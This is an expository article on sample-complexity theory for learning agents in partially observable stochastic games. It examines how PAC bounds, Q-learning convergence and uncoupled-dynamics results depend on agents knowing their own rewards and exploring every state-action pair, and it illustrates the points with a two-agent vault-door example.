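# Full self-knowledge and full exploration as assumptions about learning agents in partially observed multi-agent settings

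## The learning problem and the two assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, and each agent's reward usually depends on what the others do. Often no agent sees everything that matters. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) gives the examples of poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, and teams of robots that have only their own noisy cameras.

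Much of the theory concerns how much experience an agent needs before it acts almost as well as it possibly could. Theorems that quantify this usually assume both that the agent has complete information about its own side of the interaction, especially its rewards, and that it eventually tries every action in every situation. Stating either assumption exactly requires a model of the interaction and a definition of "almost as well".

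### The game

The usual model is the partially observed stochastic game, which many papers call a partially observable Markov game. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* (2022) notes that the model is closely related to the games with imperfect information that H. Kuhn described in 1953. It credits *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) with bringing the model into artificial intelligence.

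Play runs in episodes of H steps. At every step the environment is in a state s, which includes everything about the environment that affects its future. The state is hidden, and each agent i receives only a private observation oᵢ, whose probabilities depend on s. All agents then choose their actions simultaneously, forming the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The next state is s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends on the whole joint action, so no single agent controls the next state.

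Each agent also receives a private reward rᵢ. Liu and colleagues define it as a function of the agent's own observation. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) lets it depend on the hidden state and the joint action, so the reward can give an agent information it has no other way to observe.

An agent's history is the sequence of its own past actions and observations, together with its rewards where the game shows them. A policy πᵢ is a rule that assigns to every possible history a choice of action, possibly a random one. The value of a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) to agent i is the total reward it can expect over an episode:

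Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ at step 1 + rᵢ at step 2 + … + rᵢ at step H ]

*State Uncertainty* illustrates the model with two caregivers and a baby. Neither caregiver can see whether the baby is hungry or sated. They hear only whether it cries, which is an unreliable sign of hunger. Each can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. Choosing the same action halves its cost, so feeding costs each caregiver 2.5 instead of 5.

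A single caregiver could turn its history into a belief, the probability that the baby is hungry, and act on that. With two caregivers, this belief is not enough. The baby's condition also depends on what the other caregiver did, which the first did not see, so the first has to guess at the other's reasoning, which includes guesses about the first. Policies in these games therefore usually work from the raw history, and the number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, an agent has 27 deterministic policies for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

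With a single agent, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. If every agent sees the state, it becomes an ordinary stochastic game. With a single agent that sees the state, it becomes a Markov decision process, for which researchers first worked out most of the theory of learning from limited experience.

### How much experience is enough

A learning agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and often much else, so it has to spend some time exploring, that is, taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes the trade-off. An agent that explores too little may never find the best behaviour, while one that explores too much gives up reward it already knows how to get.

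Earlier theorems gave little indication of how long learning takes. The best-known one concerned Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this doesn't show how good the agent is after a thousand steps or a million. Kearns and Singh proved a finite bound for general Markov decision processes. The number of actions their algorithm needs grows only polynomially in the number of states, the size of the rewards, the time horizon, and the accuracy and confidence demanded. They considered the assumption that their agent observes the state an important caveat.

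Results of this kind now usually take the form of a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". In the version that Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives for a single agent, an algorithm has the guarantee if, after N(ε, δ) episodes, it outputs a policy π̂ for which

Pr[ V(best policy) − V(π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the loss one is willing to accept and δ the probability that the whole procedure fails, say because of an unlucky run of data. N(ε, δ) is the sample complexity: the amount of experience that suffices for that accuracy with that probability. For a finite Markov decision process the sharpest rate Steier reports is

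(number of states) × (number of actions) × H³ / ε²

episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times the experience. Confidence is much cheaper, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

In a game "the best policy" has no meaning until one knows what the others do. The usual replacement is the epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i. Then π is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

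Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε

An ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0 is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Under a PAC guarantee for a game, the policies the algorithm returns form an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) requires more in two-player games with visible states. If an exact equilibrium exists, the agents' combined reward must also come within ε of the highest that any exact equilibrium yields. If none exists, the algorithm may instead correctly report that.

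Another kind of theorem follows one learner and holds everybody else fixed. Ceren, Doshi and Banerjee (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Multiagent Settings*, do this for partially observed stochastic games. Their learner starts from some policy, changes the action it takes after one particular series of observations, plays both versions many times and keeps the change if it pays. To compare two versions reliably it needs up to

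k = (2Λ² / ε²) · ln(2M / δ′)

sampled episodes of each, rounded up, where M is the number of such one-action changes, δ′ is the share of δ set aside for the current stage, and Λ is 2H times the gap between the largest and the smallest possible reward. The result is only a local optimum, meaning that no single change of this sort would improve the policy by more than ε. It is expensive all the same. Their test case was a small two-agent game in which the players listen for growls to work out which door hides a tiger, and for creaks that give away which door the other player has opened. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 the formula asks for 320,200 samples.

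### The two assumptions

Full self-knowledge is the assumption that an agent knows its own actions, observations and rewards completely and accurately. Full exploration is the assumption that every state-action pair is eventually visited as often as the estimates require.

Neither name is a standard term for these conditions, which papers state under various headings or build into the set-up without comment. Self-information is usually built in without comment. Liu and colleagues list the reward functions among the things the learner knows, and add in a footnote that this amounts to including the reward in the observation. He and Parker give their algorithm the rewards as input. The learners of Jordan and Kamgarpour do not know the reward function in advance and cannot observe other agents' actions or rewards, but each has a complete record of its own actions, observations and rewards. The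 same is true of the learner of Ceren and colleagues, which must also know the largest and smallest possible reward beforehand. The papers therefore differ in whether an agent must know the reward function or only the rewards it receives, but in all four an agent can find out how much reward it has just received.

Coverage is easier to spot because authors usually list it among their assumptions, though under many names. The original condition for Q-learning was infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. *Graph Exploration for Effective Multi-agent Q-Learning* (2023) obtains coverage by assuming that every state can be reached from every other in finitely many transitions. He and Parker assume "graph reachability", which requires that, for each relevant pair, some joint policy has a positive probability of reaching it. Jordan and Kamgarpour, whose agents never see the state, require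 every short window of recent history to be "well explored". Some of these conditions are considerably stronger than others.

In a game, the "action" in a state-action pair is a joint action, so an agent cannot cover every pair by itself. He and Parker avoid this problem by letting one central learner control both players. Coverage is also defined by what happens in the environment, so it can occur without the agent knowing. *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (2021) points out that an agent that does not see the state cannot count its visits to state-action pairs, and the standard algorithms for small, finite problems depend on that count.

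Sample complexity theorems use these assumptions because their bounds must hold for every game in a class, including the hardest. Suppose two games differ only in the reward for one state-action pair, and that reward determines which policy is best. An agent that never visits the pair will have the same experiences, with the same probabilities, in both games. So will an agent that visits it often but never learns the reward it earned there, unless its other observations reveal that reward. Neither agent has any basis for behaving differently in the two games, so if the games require sufficiently different policies, it will do badly in at least one of them. More episodes do not help because they provide only the same kind of evidence. Full coverage ensures that the agent visits the pair, and complete self-information ensures that it observes its reward on each visit. The theorem can then bound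 the number of observations needed.

Another, more modest motive is that researchers often want to study one difficulty at a time. He and Parker say that they assume central control of exploration to isolate the statistical problem. That is a reasonable way to do theory, but the resulting number covers only part of the problem that a lone agent among strangers would face.

### The vault

A small game shows what each assumption does. Agents A and B stand before a vault door, and in each round they simultaneously choose to Push or Wait. If A waits, it receives 0.4 whatever B does. If A pushes alone, the door stays shut and A receives 0. If both push, the door opens and A receives either 1 or 0. The probability of receiving 1 is 0.8 in the good world and 0.1 in the bad world. The world is the same in every round, and A does not know which one it is in. A's average reward per round is as follows.

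| What the agents do | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A pushes, B waits | 0 | 0 |
| Both push | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B neither loses by pushing nor gains by waiting. It pushes with probability q in each round, and A does not know q either. When A waits, it collects its 0.4 but does not see B's action, so it does not learn whether the door would have opened. When A pushes, it observes whether it got in.

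In the definition's terms, each round is an episode. Standing outside the door and being inside the vault are different states, and only the joint action (Push, Push) leads from the first to the second. The good world and the bad world are two games that differ only in what happens inside the vault.

Suppose q = 1, so B always pushes. Pushing then always gets A into the vault. In the good world, pushing earns A 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average and waiting earns 0.4, so A should push. In the bad world, pushing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average and waiting still earns 0.4, so A should wait. Since B cannot gain by switching to Wait, each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium of its world. Always choosing the wrong action would lose A 0.4 a round in the good world and 0.3 in the bad one, so a PAC guarantee with ε below 0.3 keeps A from settling on the wrong action in either world,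 with probability at least 1 − δ.

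## Where the sample complexity proofs use the assumptions

Most sample complexity theorems use a counting argument. If an agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the frequencies it has recorded are close to the true probabilities, and a policy that is best for those frequencies is nearly best in the real environment. *Lecture 2b* (Zhang, 2025) gives a short version for a single agent that sees the state. The estimation part also applies to a game with visible states if "action" means joint action and one central learner controls every agent.

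### The counting proof

The learner first estimates the transition probabilities. After it has tried action a in state s a total of n times, its estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of those tries that led to s′. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment as though the estimates were exact.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate can be off. In the form that Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, gives, it applies to n independent draws from one distribution whose values lie between a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

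|average of the draws − true mean| ≤ (b − a) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, 185 visits are enough to estimate the mean reward to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, since ln(40) / 0.02 = 184.4.

The learner needs all its estimates to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of K estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the "union bound"), so each can be allowed a failure probability of δ/K. This changes ln(2/δ) in the formula to ln(2K/δ). A game with three states and two agents who have two actions each has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 state-action pairs. To know all twelve mean rewards within 0.1 at 95% confidence, the learner needs 309 visits to each pair, since ln(480) / 0.02 = 308.7.

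The logarithm keeps the number of visits per pair low, but each pair still needs its own visits, 3,708 in all. This becomes a serious problem with more agents, because each additional agent with two actions doubles the number of joint actions. All the bounds that Liu and colleagues prove grow exponentially with the number of players. For card games and similar games with imperfect information, their bound contains the product of the players' numbers of possible observations, whereas the bounds for specialised algorithms contain the sum. For five players with ten observations each, the product is 100,000 and the sum is 50.

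The next step turns errors in the model into errors in value. Let M be the true environment and M̂ the estimated one. For any policy π, the "simulation lemma" gives the difference exactly:

V(π in M) − V(π in M̂) = Σₕ E[ Σ over s′ of (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ]

Here V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is the reward the policy would still collect from s′ onwards in the estimated environment, and E averages over the states and actions that the policy meets at step h in the true one. If each reward is at most 1, the remaining reward is at most H, and there are H steps, so an error in the probabilities can count up to H² times. Zhang combines this with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. For S states and A actions, the value of every policy is then off by at most

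S · H² · √( ln(2S²AH/δ) / (2n) )

The learner's policy is the best one in M̂. It can therefore fall short of the truly best policy only because M̂ undervalues that policy or overvalues the learner's own. If each of these errors is at most ε/2, the loss is at most ε, and solving for n gives

n = 2S²H⁴ · ln(2S²AH/δ) / ε²

visits to every pair at every step of the episode. For the twelve-pair game with three steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 million. Zhang calls the analysis coarse, and much of that number comes from the proof technique. Kalyanakrishnan and Shah prove smaller bounds for the same method when δ is small.

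The proofs use full self-knowledge in the simulation lemma. Zhang assumes "for simplicity" that the learner knows the reward function, and Jamieson gives the true and estimated environments the same rewards. The rewards then cancel at every step, so the lemma contains no reward term. If the learner has to estimate the rewards too, the errors in its estimates remain in the sum. These errors do little harm if the learner observes a reward on every visit, because Hoeffding's inequality then also bounds the error in the average reward. If the learner never observes rewards and nothing else reveals them, its estimates stay at its initial guesses. An error of 0.2 in every guess can then distort the value of a ten-step policy by 2, however large n becomes.

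The proof assumes full coverage by taking n samples of every state-action pair. Zhang's learner can do this because it has a "generative model", a simulator that it can query for any state and action. An agent in a real environment has to reach a state before it can sample an action there. If it visits the rarest pair in a fraction p of its episodes, n visits take about n/p episodes, and if p is zero, no number of episodes is enough. A lower bound on p is called a reachability constant.

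An exploring agent also chooses where to go next based on what has happened so far, so the number of visits is no longer fixed in advance, but Hoeffding's inequality requires it to be. Zhang handles this by also applying the union bound over the possible numbers of visits, which adds only another logarithmic term.

For games with visible states, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) nearly states both requirements together. Its agents begin with no information about transitions or rewards. They learn by choosing a joint policy and recording the states, actions and rewards that follow. The data therefore include the rewards but don't guarantee coverage. The paper warns that the data may contain too few visits to state-action pairs with large rewards, which usually leads to poor sample complexity.

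Dividing by the frequency of the rarest case is far more expensive when agents don't see the state. The learners of Jordan and Kamgarpour work from the last m steps of their history, and any particular window of m steps becomes rarer as m grows. The bound on their sample complexity contains the factor

(A / (βε))²ᵐ

where A is the number of actions and β a constant of the game. With two actions, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, every additional step of memory multiplies this factor by 1,600.

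### What the visits cost in the vault

Suppose B pushes in only one round out of a hundred, so q = 0.01. A needs 185 visits to the vault to estimate its average reward there to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. A has to push about 185 / 0.01 = 18,500 times to get that many visits. To be 95% sure of getting them, it should plan on about 20,800 pushes.

A gives up 0.4 each time it pushes instead of waiting, which adds up to 7,400 over 18,500 rounds. It recovers about 148 inside the vault in the good world and about 19 in the bad one, so its net loss is about 7,300 in either. If q = 0, A never visits the vault and loses 0.4 a round for as long as it keeps trying.

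A may not need to know what is inside, since waiting is better in both worlds against a partner who almost never pushes. One family of theorems covers such cases by requiring only that an agent act near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses algorithms that meet this requirement, called "PAC-MDP" algorithms. The best-known one, R-MAX, treats every state-action pair as having the highest possible value until it has visited the pair m times, then uses what it has recorded.

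The proof for such algorithms instead counts visits to unfamiliar state-action pairs. Each pair can be unfamiliar for at most m visits, so the agent can make at most S × A × m such visits. As long as it has a fair chance of reaching an unfamiliar pair, it will soon use up some of these visits. Once it has almost no chance, its records are accurate for nearly everything it can reach, and its policy is close to the best available from its current position. A pair it never visits doesn't weaken the guarantee, because that pair could hardly have affected its reward.

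If A follows this rule with m = 185 and treats B's fixed habit as part of the environment, then after 185 pushes its estimate of q is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. The door will typically have opened about twice, so A can put q at no more than about 0.11. Even if the vault gave a reward of 1 every time, pushing would then earn at most about 0.11 a round, so A goes back to waiting. It has lost about 73 in reward by experimenting, instead of 7,300. A still doesn't know whether it is in the good world, which would matter if B began to push more often.

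*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) lists as strengths of the PAC-MDP approach that it doesn't assume every state is reachable and doesn't need a reset action or a simulator. The paper also describes a serious practical drawback, which is that these algorithms often explore far too much and collect little reward for a long time, and that researchers who ran them in experiments often tuned the parameters until the guarantee no longer applied. The proofs depend as much as Zhang's on the agent observing its rewards, because the agent needs a record of them to replace its optimistic guesses.

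### Convergence without a rate

The older theorem about Q-learning requires unlimited coverage and gives no number of visits in return. After trying a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the algorithm replaces its estimate Q(s, a) by

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · (largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) ]

where α is the learning rate and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 under two explicit conditions. The rewards must be bounded, and for every pair the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite. Because each rate is below 1, the first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

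Their proof uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one step of experience: the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the learning rate α. The bottom card holds the algorithm's initial values. To replay an action in a state, one goes down the deck to the most recent card for that state and action and tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, one collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state. On tails, one throws the card away and looks for an earlier one. The Q-values are exactly the best achievable values in this card game, and the game resembles the real environment more closely as the deck grows.

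The deck argument uses both assumptions. It needs full exploration because, if the agent has tried a pair only finitely often, there is always some chance that every toss comes up tails and the search ends at the bottom card, so part of the initial guess stays in the value permanently. It needs full self-knowledge because a card cannot be replayed without a reward on it.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that infinitely many trials of every pair might seem "a strong condition", but added that, under the random transitions and rewards of their theorem, no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. That is true of a guarantee in the limit, which is very weak. In the vault, if A pushes infinitely often, the theorem applies equally to q = 0.01 and to q = 0.000000001, even though 185 visits would take 185 billion pushes at the smaller value.

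One way to obtain a rate is to assume the coverage. In a separate paper on Q-learning, Kearns and Singh assume a "parallel sampling model" that provides samples of all state-action pairs together. Another approach is to derive the infinite visits from the way the agents explore. In *Graph Exploration for Effective Multi-agent Q-Learning*, each agent favours actions whose values its neighbours estimate very differently, since disagreement suggests that they have tried the action too seldom. The proof covers an exact version of this rule, which contains an expected value that the agents can only approximate in practice. It also assumes that each agent acts in its own identical copy of the environment, where no agent can obstruct another. The paper excludes tasks such as lifting an object too heavy for one agent, so its proof does not apply to the vault door.

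### A theorem for partially observed stochastic games

All the proofs discussed so far require an agent that knows which state it has visited. Ceren and colleagues remove this requirement with a learner that compares whole policies by their rewards and estimates nothing about individual states. The learner therefore has to cover its own possible histories, which it can recognise.

The method extends an algorithm by Perkins called Monte Carlo exploring starts for partially observable Markov decision processes, or MCES-P. The paper calls each one-action change to the policy a "transformation". Nothing earlier in the episode can depend on such a change, so the learner compares only the rewards that follow it. With Λ, M, ε and δ′ as in the sample bound k given earlier, it can accept the change after p < k samples of each version if the new average is higher by more than

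Λ · √( ln(2(k − 1)M / δ′) / (2p) )

This margin shrinks as p grows, so the learner can adopt a large improvement early. A small improvement may take all k samples, at which point the margin is ε/2. The factor k − 1 accounts for checking the result after every sample. At the m-th stage δ′ is 6δ / (m²π²), and these amounts add up to at most δ however many stages there are.

Their first theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner adopts has a strictly higher expected value than the one before, and the last is a local optimum to within ε. If the number of possible transformations is finite, the procedure also ends with probability 1. The proof repeats the counting argument with policies instead of state-action pairs. The learner can err by adopting a worse policy or overlooking a better one, either before k samples or at k. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability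 of each error, and the union bound adds these probabilities over all transformations, sample counts and stages. The other agent must follow a fixed policy, or draw from a fixed mixture of policies, because Hoeffding's inequality requires samples from an unchanging distribution.

In his dissertation, Ceren (2018), in *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning*, describes this learner as behaving as if the opponent did not exist. The 2016 paper also has a version that predicts the opponent, MCES-IP. It divides observations into public signals about the state and private signals about what the other agent has just done. In the tiger game the growls are public and the creaks private. The learner receives quite a lot in advance:

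- the probabilities of the private signals given the joint action
- a list of possible models of the other agent, with a prior over them
- the largest and smallest reward it could get for each action of the other agent

The agent doesn't know the transition or reward functions, but it sees the reward at each step. Without those rewards, it would have no averages to compare.

Predicting the other agent's actions reduces the number of samples needed, because rewards vary less once those actions are fixed. This lowers Λ, and k grows with the square of Λ, so in the tiger game k falls from 320,200 to as little as 106,822. The guarantee stays the same if the private signals reveal the other agent's actions perfectly. A modified bound covers imperfect signals, but it requires the learner to know how often its predictions are wrong.

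However, the learner must now keep separate averages for each sequence of actions it predicts. In the paper's worst-case calculation, k must fall by a factor at least as large as the number of these sequences. With two public observations and three steps, that number can reach 7, but k fell only by a factor of 3, so the argument for prediction depends on the experiments.

Ceren and colleagues tested both versions on three games: the tiger game, a drone looking for a fugitive on a six-square grid, and an investigator trying to seize money that another agent is laundering. The opponent followed either one policy or a mixture of two. The table gives the mean number of samples per transformation. With prediction, the count is for a single predicted sequence of actions.

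| Game | Opponent | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | One policy | 156,328 | 72,740 |
| Tiger | Mixture | 219,057 | 117,504 |
| Drone | One policy | 32,397 | 6,437 |
| Drone | Mixture | 42,126 | 19,499 |
| Money laundering | One policy | 20,717 | 1,947 |
| Money laundering | Mixture | 20,247 | 3,174 |

In more than 80% of runs the two versions reached the same policy, and the predicting version took on average less than half as many samples to get there. This is good evidence that prediction helps in the tiger game, where they played 105 games, but weaker evidence for the other two, where they played 9 and 13. The signals were also noisy 15% of the time, so the experiments don't test the theorem that assumes perfect signals. *PALO Bounds for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, a later paper by Ceren, He and colleagues, extends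 the approach to teams and again reports better policies from fewer samples, across six test problems.

Coverage still requires many episodes. To establish that a policy is locally optimal, the learner may need up to k samples for every transformation, including those after rare sequences of observations. If a sequence occurs in one episode out of a hundred, collecting 320,200 samples of it takes about 32 million episodes. This contributed a great deal to run times in the paper's experiments, so the learner was allowed to ignore rare sequences as long as the estimated loss stayed within a limit. In the tiger game, it ignored 34 of the 43 sequences on average. With a permitted loss of 15% of the largest possible difference in reward over an episode, the total sample bound fell from about 15.9 million to 2.1 million.

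Calculating that loss requires the probability of each sequence. The learner doesn't have these probabilities, so it uses the frequencies it has observed, which are described in the paper as a crude approximation. Those frequencies also depend on the learner's own policy. A sequence that is rare now may become common after a few transformations, but the algorithm never restores a dropped sequence.

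## What complete self-information contains

Some of the proofs so far need an agent that knows its reward function in advance, while others need only the rewards it receives. Complete self-information, the fullest version of the assumption, has five parts, and an agent can lack any one of them while having the others. The agent

- knows which action it took
- remembers its own history
- sees each reward it receives
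- knows its reward function in advance, including for outcomes it has never met
- knows the policy it will follow later

### Lacking one part at a time

Suppose A is a robot whose arm stays still one time in four when it tries to push the vault door, and A records a push anyway. If B always pushes in the good world, A will estimate the value of pushing from its records as 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 instead of 0.8. A could notice the fault, because only waiting gives a reward of exactly 0.4. If waiting instead gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and B pushed only some of the time, a reward of 0 outside the door could follow either a real push or a failed one. The error may not matter much, since 0.7 is the correct average for *trying* to push with that arm, and A can only choose to try. It matters more if the fault comes and goes, or if A passes its records to a robot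 with a working arm.

An agent has what game theorists call "perfect recall" if it remembers every observation it has made and every action it has taken. In the tiger game, suppose each growl is heard from the tiger's door 85% of the time. A listener who starts out thinking both doors equally likely and hears two growls from the left, with no door opened in between, can be 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. A listener who remembers only the latest growl can never be more than 85% sure. Learning from one episode to the next needs much less memory. For example, an agent can estimate an average reward by keeping only the number of rewards and their sum.

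An agent can also know its actions and remember everything without seeing its rewards, for example if the vault pays into an account that A cannot read.

A learns much less from seeing its rewards than from knowing the function that produces them. If A knows that it is in the bad world, it knows that pushing earns at most 0.1 on average whatever B does, so it can wait from the first round and never explore. If A knows that it is in the good world, pushing earns 0.8q on average, so A should push if q is above 0.5. It only has to estimate q, and 185 pushes are again enough to do that to within 0.1, even if the door never opens. If A only sees its rewards, it needs 185 visits to the vault, which take about 18,500 pushes if B pushes in one round out of a hundred.

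Knowing the function doesn't necessarily reveal the rewards either. If A knows that it is in the good world but can't see its reward, it knows that a visit is worth 0.8 on average, but not whether the reward for this visit was 1 or 0. In Liu and colleagues' model, though, an agent that knows the function can calculate each reward from its own observation.

Finally, A may know all of this and still not know what it will do tomorrow. Suppose B always pushes, A knows that the world is good, and A can push tomorrow only if it buys a pass for 0.3 today. Pushing earns 0.4 more than waiting, so the pass is worth buying only if A is at least 75% sure that it will push. A may be less sure than that if it often doesn't follow its plans, or if someone else can change its policy overnight.

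### When other agents help produce the reward

With several agents, the reward function is larger and harder to learn. In the game with the two caregivers, the baby has two possible states and each caregiver has three actions, so each caregiver's reward function has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 entries. A caregiver who has just fed the baby has received the reward in one of six entries, depending on whether the baby was hungry and what the other caregiver did, neither of which it saw. If it knows the function, it may be able to work out what happened from the reward. For example, the penalty for feeding is halved if both feed, so a full penalty reveals that the other caregiver did something else. Without the function, the caregiver doesn't know which entry its reward came from.

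More data may not solve this problem. Suppose A can no longer tell whether the vault door opened, and pushing gives A a reward of 1 in a tenth of rounds and 0 in the rest. A would see this in the bad world if B always pushed, and also in the good world if B pushed in one round out of eight, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. A should wait in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter for now. It matters a great deal if B might start to push more often, because the average reward from pushing could then rise to as much as 0.8 in the good world but never above 0.1 in the bad one.

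An agent can still learn from rewards it cannot explain if the others keep their behaviour fixed for long enough. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two algorithms for games with visible states. In the first, each player also sees the joint action and its own payoff, so it can record which joint action led to which payoff. In the second, each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs, but all players keep their policies fixed throughout each episode. Both algorithms approach a kind of equilibrium weaker than Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to one fixed action in the current state if play afterwards continues as before. For the second algorithm, the bound on the remaining gain shrinks with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes.

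Without such cooperation, a lone learner can expect less. *Online Learning For Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and Zhang, 2026) considers two-player games in which the learner never sees its opponent's actions or policy. It cites a result by Tian and colleagues that any guarantee such a learner has against the best fixed policy in hindsight must allow for a shortfall that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Tian and colleagues therefore compared their learner with the value of the game at a Nash equilibrium, a less demanding standard. Their algorithm's total shortfall against that value after K episodes is at most of the order of K^(2/3), so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

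### What game theory assumes players know

Game theorists have studied what players can achieve with different amounts of knowledge about payoffs.

| Setting | What a player knows about its own payoffs | What it knows about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian game | Usually its whole payoff function | Probabilities for their payoff functions |
| Uncoupled learning | Its whole payoff function | How they play, but not their payoffs |
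| Payoff-only learning | The payoffs it has received | Nothing, possibly not even that they exist |

John Harsanyi introduced the Bayesian game in 1967. Each player has a "type" that determines its payoff function, and all players start from the same probabilities for everyone's types. A player usually learns its own type before it acts. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) also includes uncertainty about a player's own type, but each player has a separate policy for every type it might have, so its actions still depend on its actual type.

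In the vault, the good and bad worlds can serve as two equally likely types of A. Suppose B always pushes. If A knows its type, it pushes as the good type and waits as the bad one, earning an average of (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 a round. If A doesn't know its type and can't learn it, it always pushes, because pushing earns an average of (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, slightly more than waiting. Knowing its type raises A's average by 0.15 a round. The usual Bayesian game assumes A has this knowledge from the start, but a learner has to explore to get it.

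#### Uncoupled learning

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players can achieve if each knows its own payoff function but not the others'. In their model, players adjust their mixed strategies continuously, a mixed strategy being a set of probabilities for a player's actions. Player i follows a rule of the form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

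where x contains every player's current mixed strategy and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. A rule is "uncoupled" if, as here, it doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. The players may otherwise behave as foolishly or as cleverly as they like, as long as the rule is smooth. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such rule guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even if every game in question has only one.

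One of their two proofs uses a game with three players, each of whom chooses Left or Right. Player 1 wins a prize of 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses Left with probability 1/2.

Suppose one payoff changes, so that player 3 receives a instead of 1 when it chooses Left and player 1 chooses Right. In equilibrium player 3 must be indifferent between its actions, which requires player 1 to choose Left with probability y = a / (1 + a). If a rises from 1 to 1.04, y rises from 0.50 to about 0.51, even though player 1's own payoffs have not changed. The equilibrium probabilities for players 2 and 3 stay at 1/2.

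If the rule always leads to equilibrium, player 1 must stop adjusting at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the changed game. Player 1 has the same payoff function in both games, so an uncoupled rule makes it behave identically in both. So it must also stop at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y close to 1/2. If something pushes player 1 slightly away from 1/2 while the others stay at 1/2, player 1 doesn't move back. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.

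The contradiction comes from the matrix that records how each player's rate of adjustment responds to small changes in each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries, which give each player's response to changes in its own strategy, are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero. But Hart and Mas-Colell require the equilibrium to be stable in the standard sense that every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative.

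The players in this proof know their own payoff functions perfectly and see everyone's current strategy. Each can therefore check whether it is playing a best response, but the players still aren't guaranteed to reach equilibrium. So, at least for learners of this kind, complete self-information doesn't remove the need to know something about the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. In general games, some uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibrium, which is weaker and allows the players' actions to be coordinated.

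The theorem also depends on the players having very little memory. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) let players keep additional internal variables, such as forecasts or summaries of past payoffs. They show that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, some uncoupled rule of this kind leads to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. They also give a version that uses only the payoffs players receive. However, they construct pairs of games for which any rule that learns the fully mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other. No single rule therefore works for every game, and a designer would need to know something about the game to choose the right one.

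Randomness can also help players manage with far less memory than perfect recall. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random need to remember only the last two periods to converge almost surely to a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), provided that one exists.

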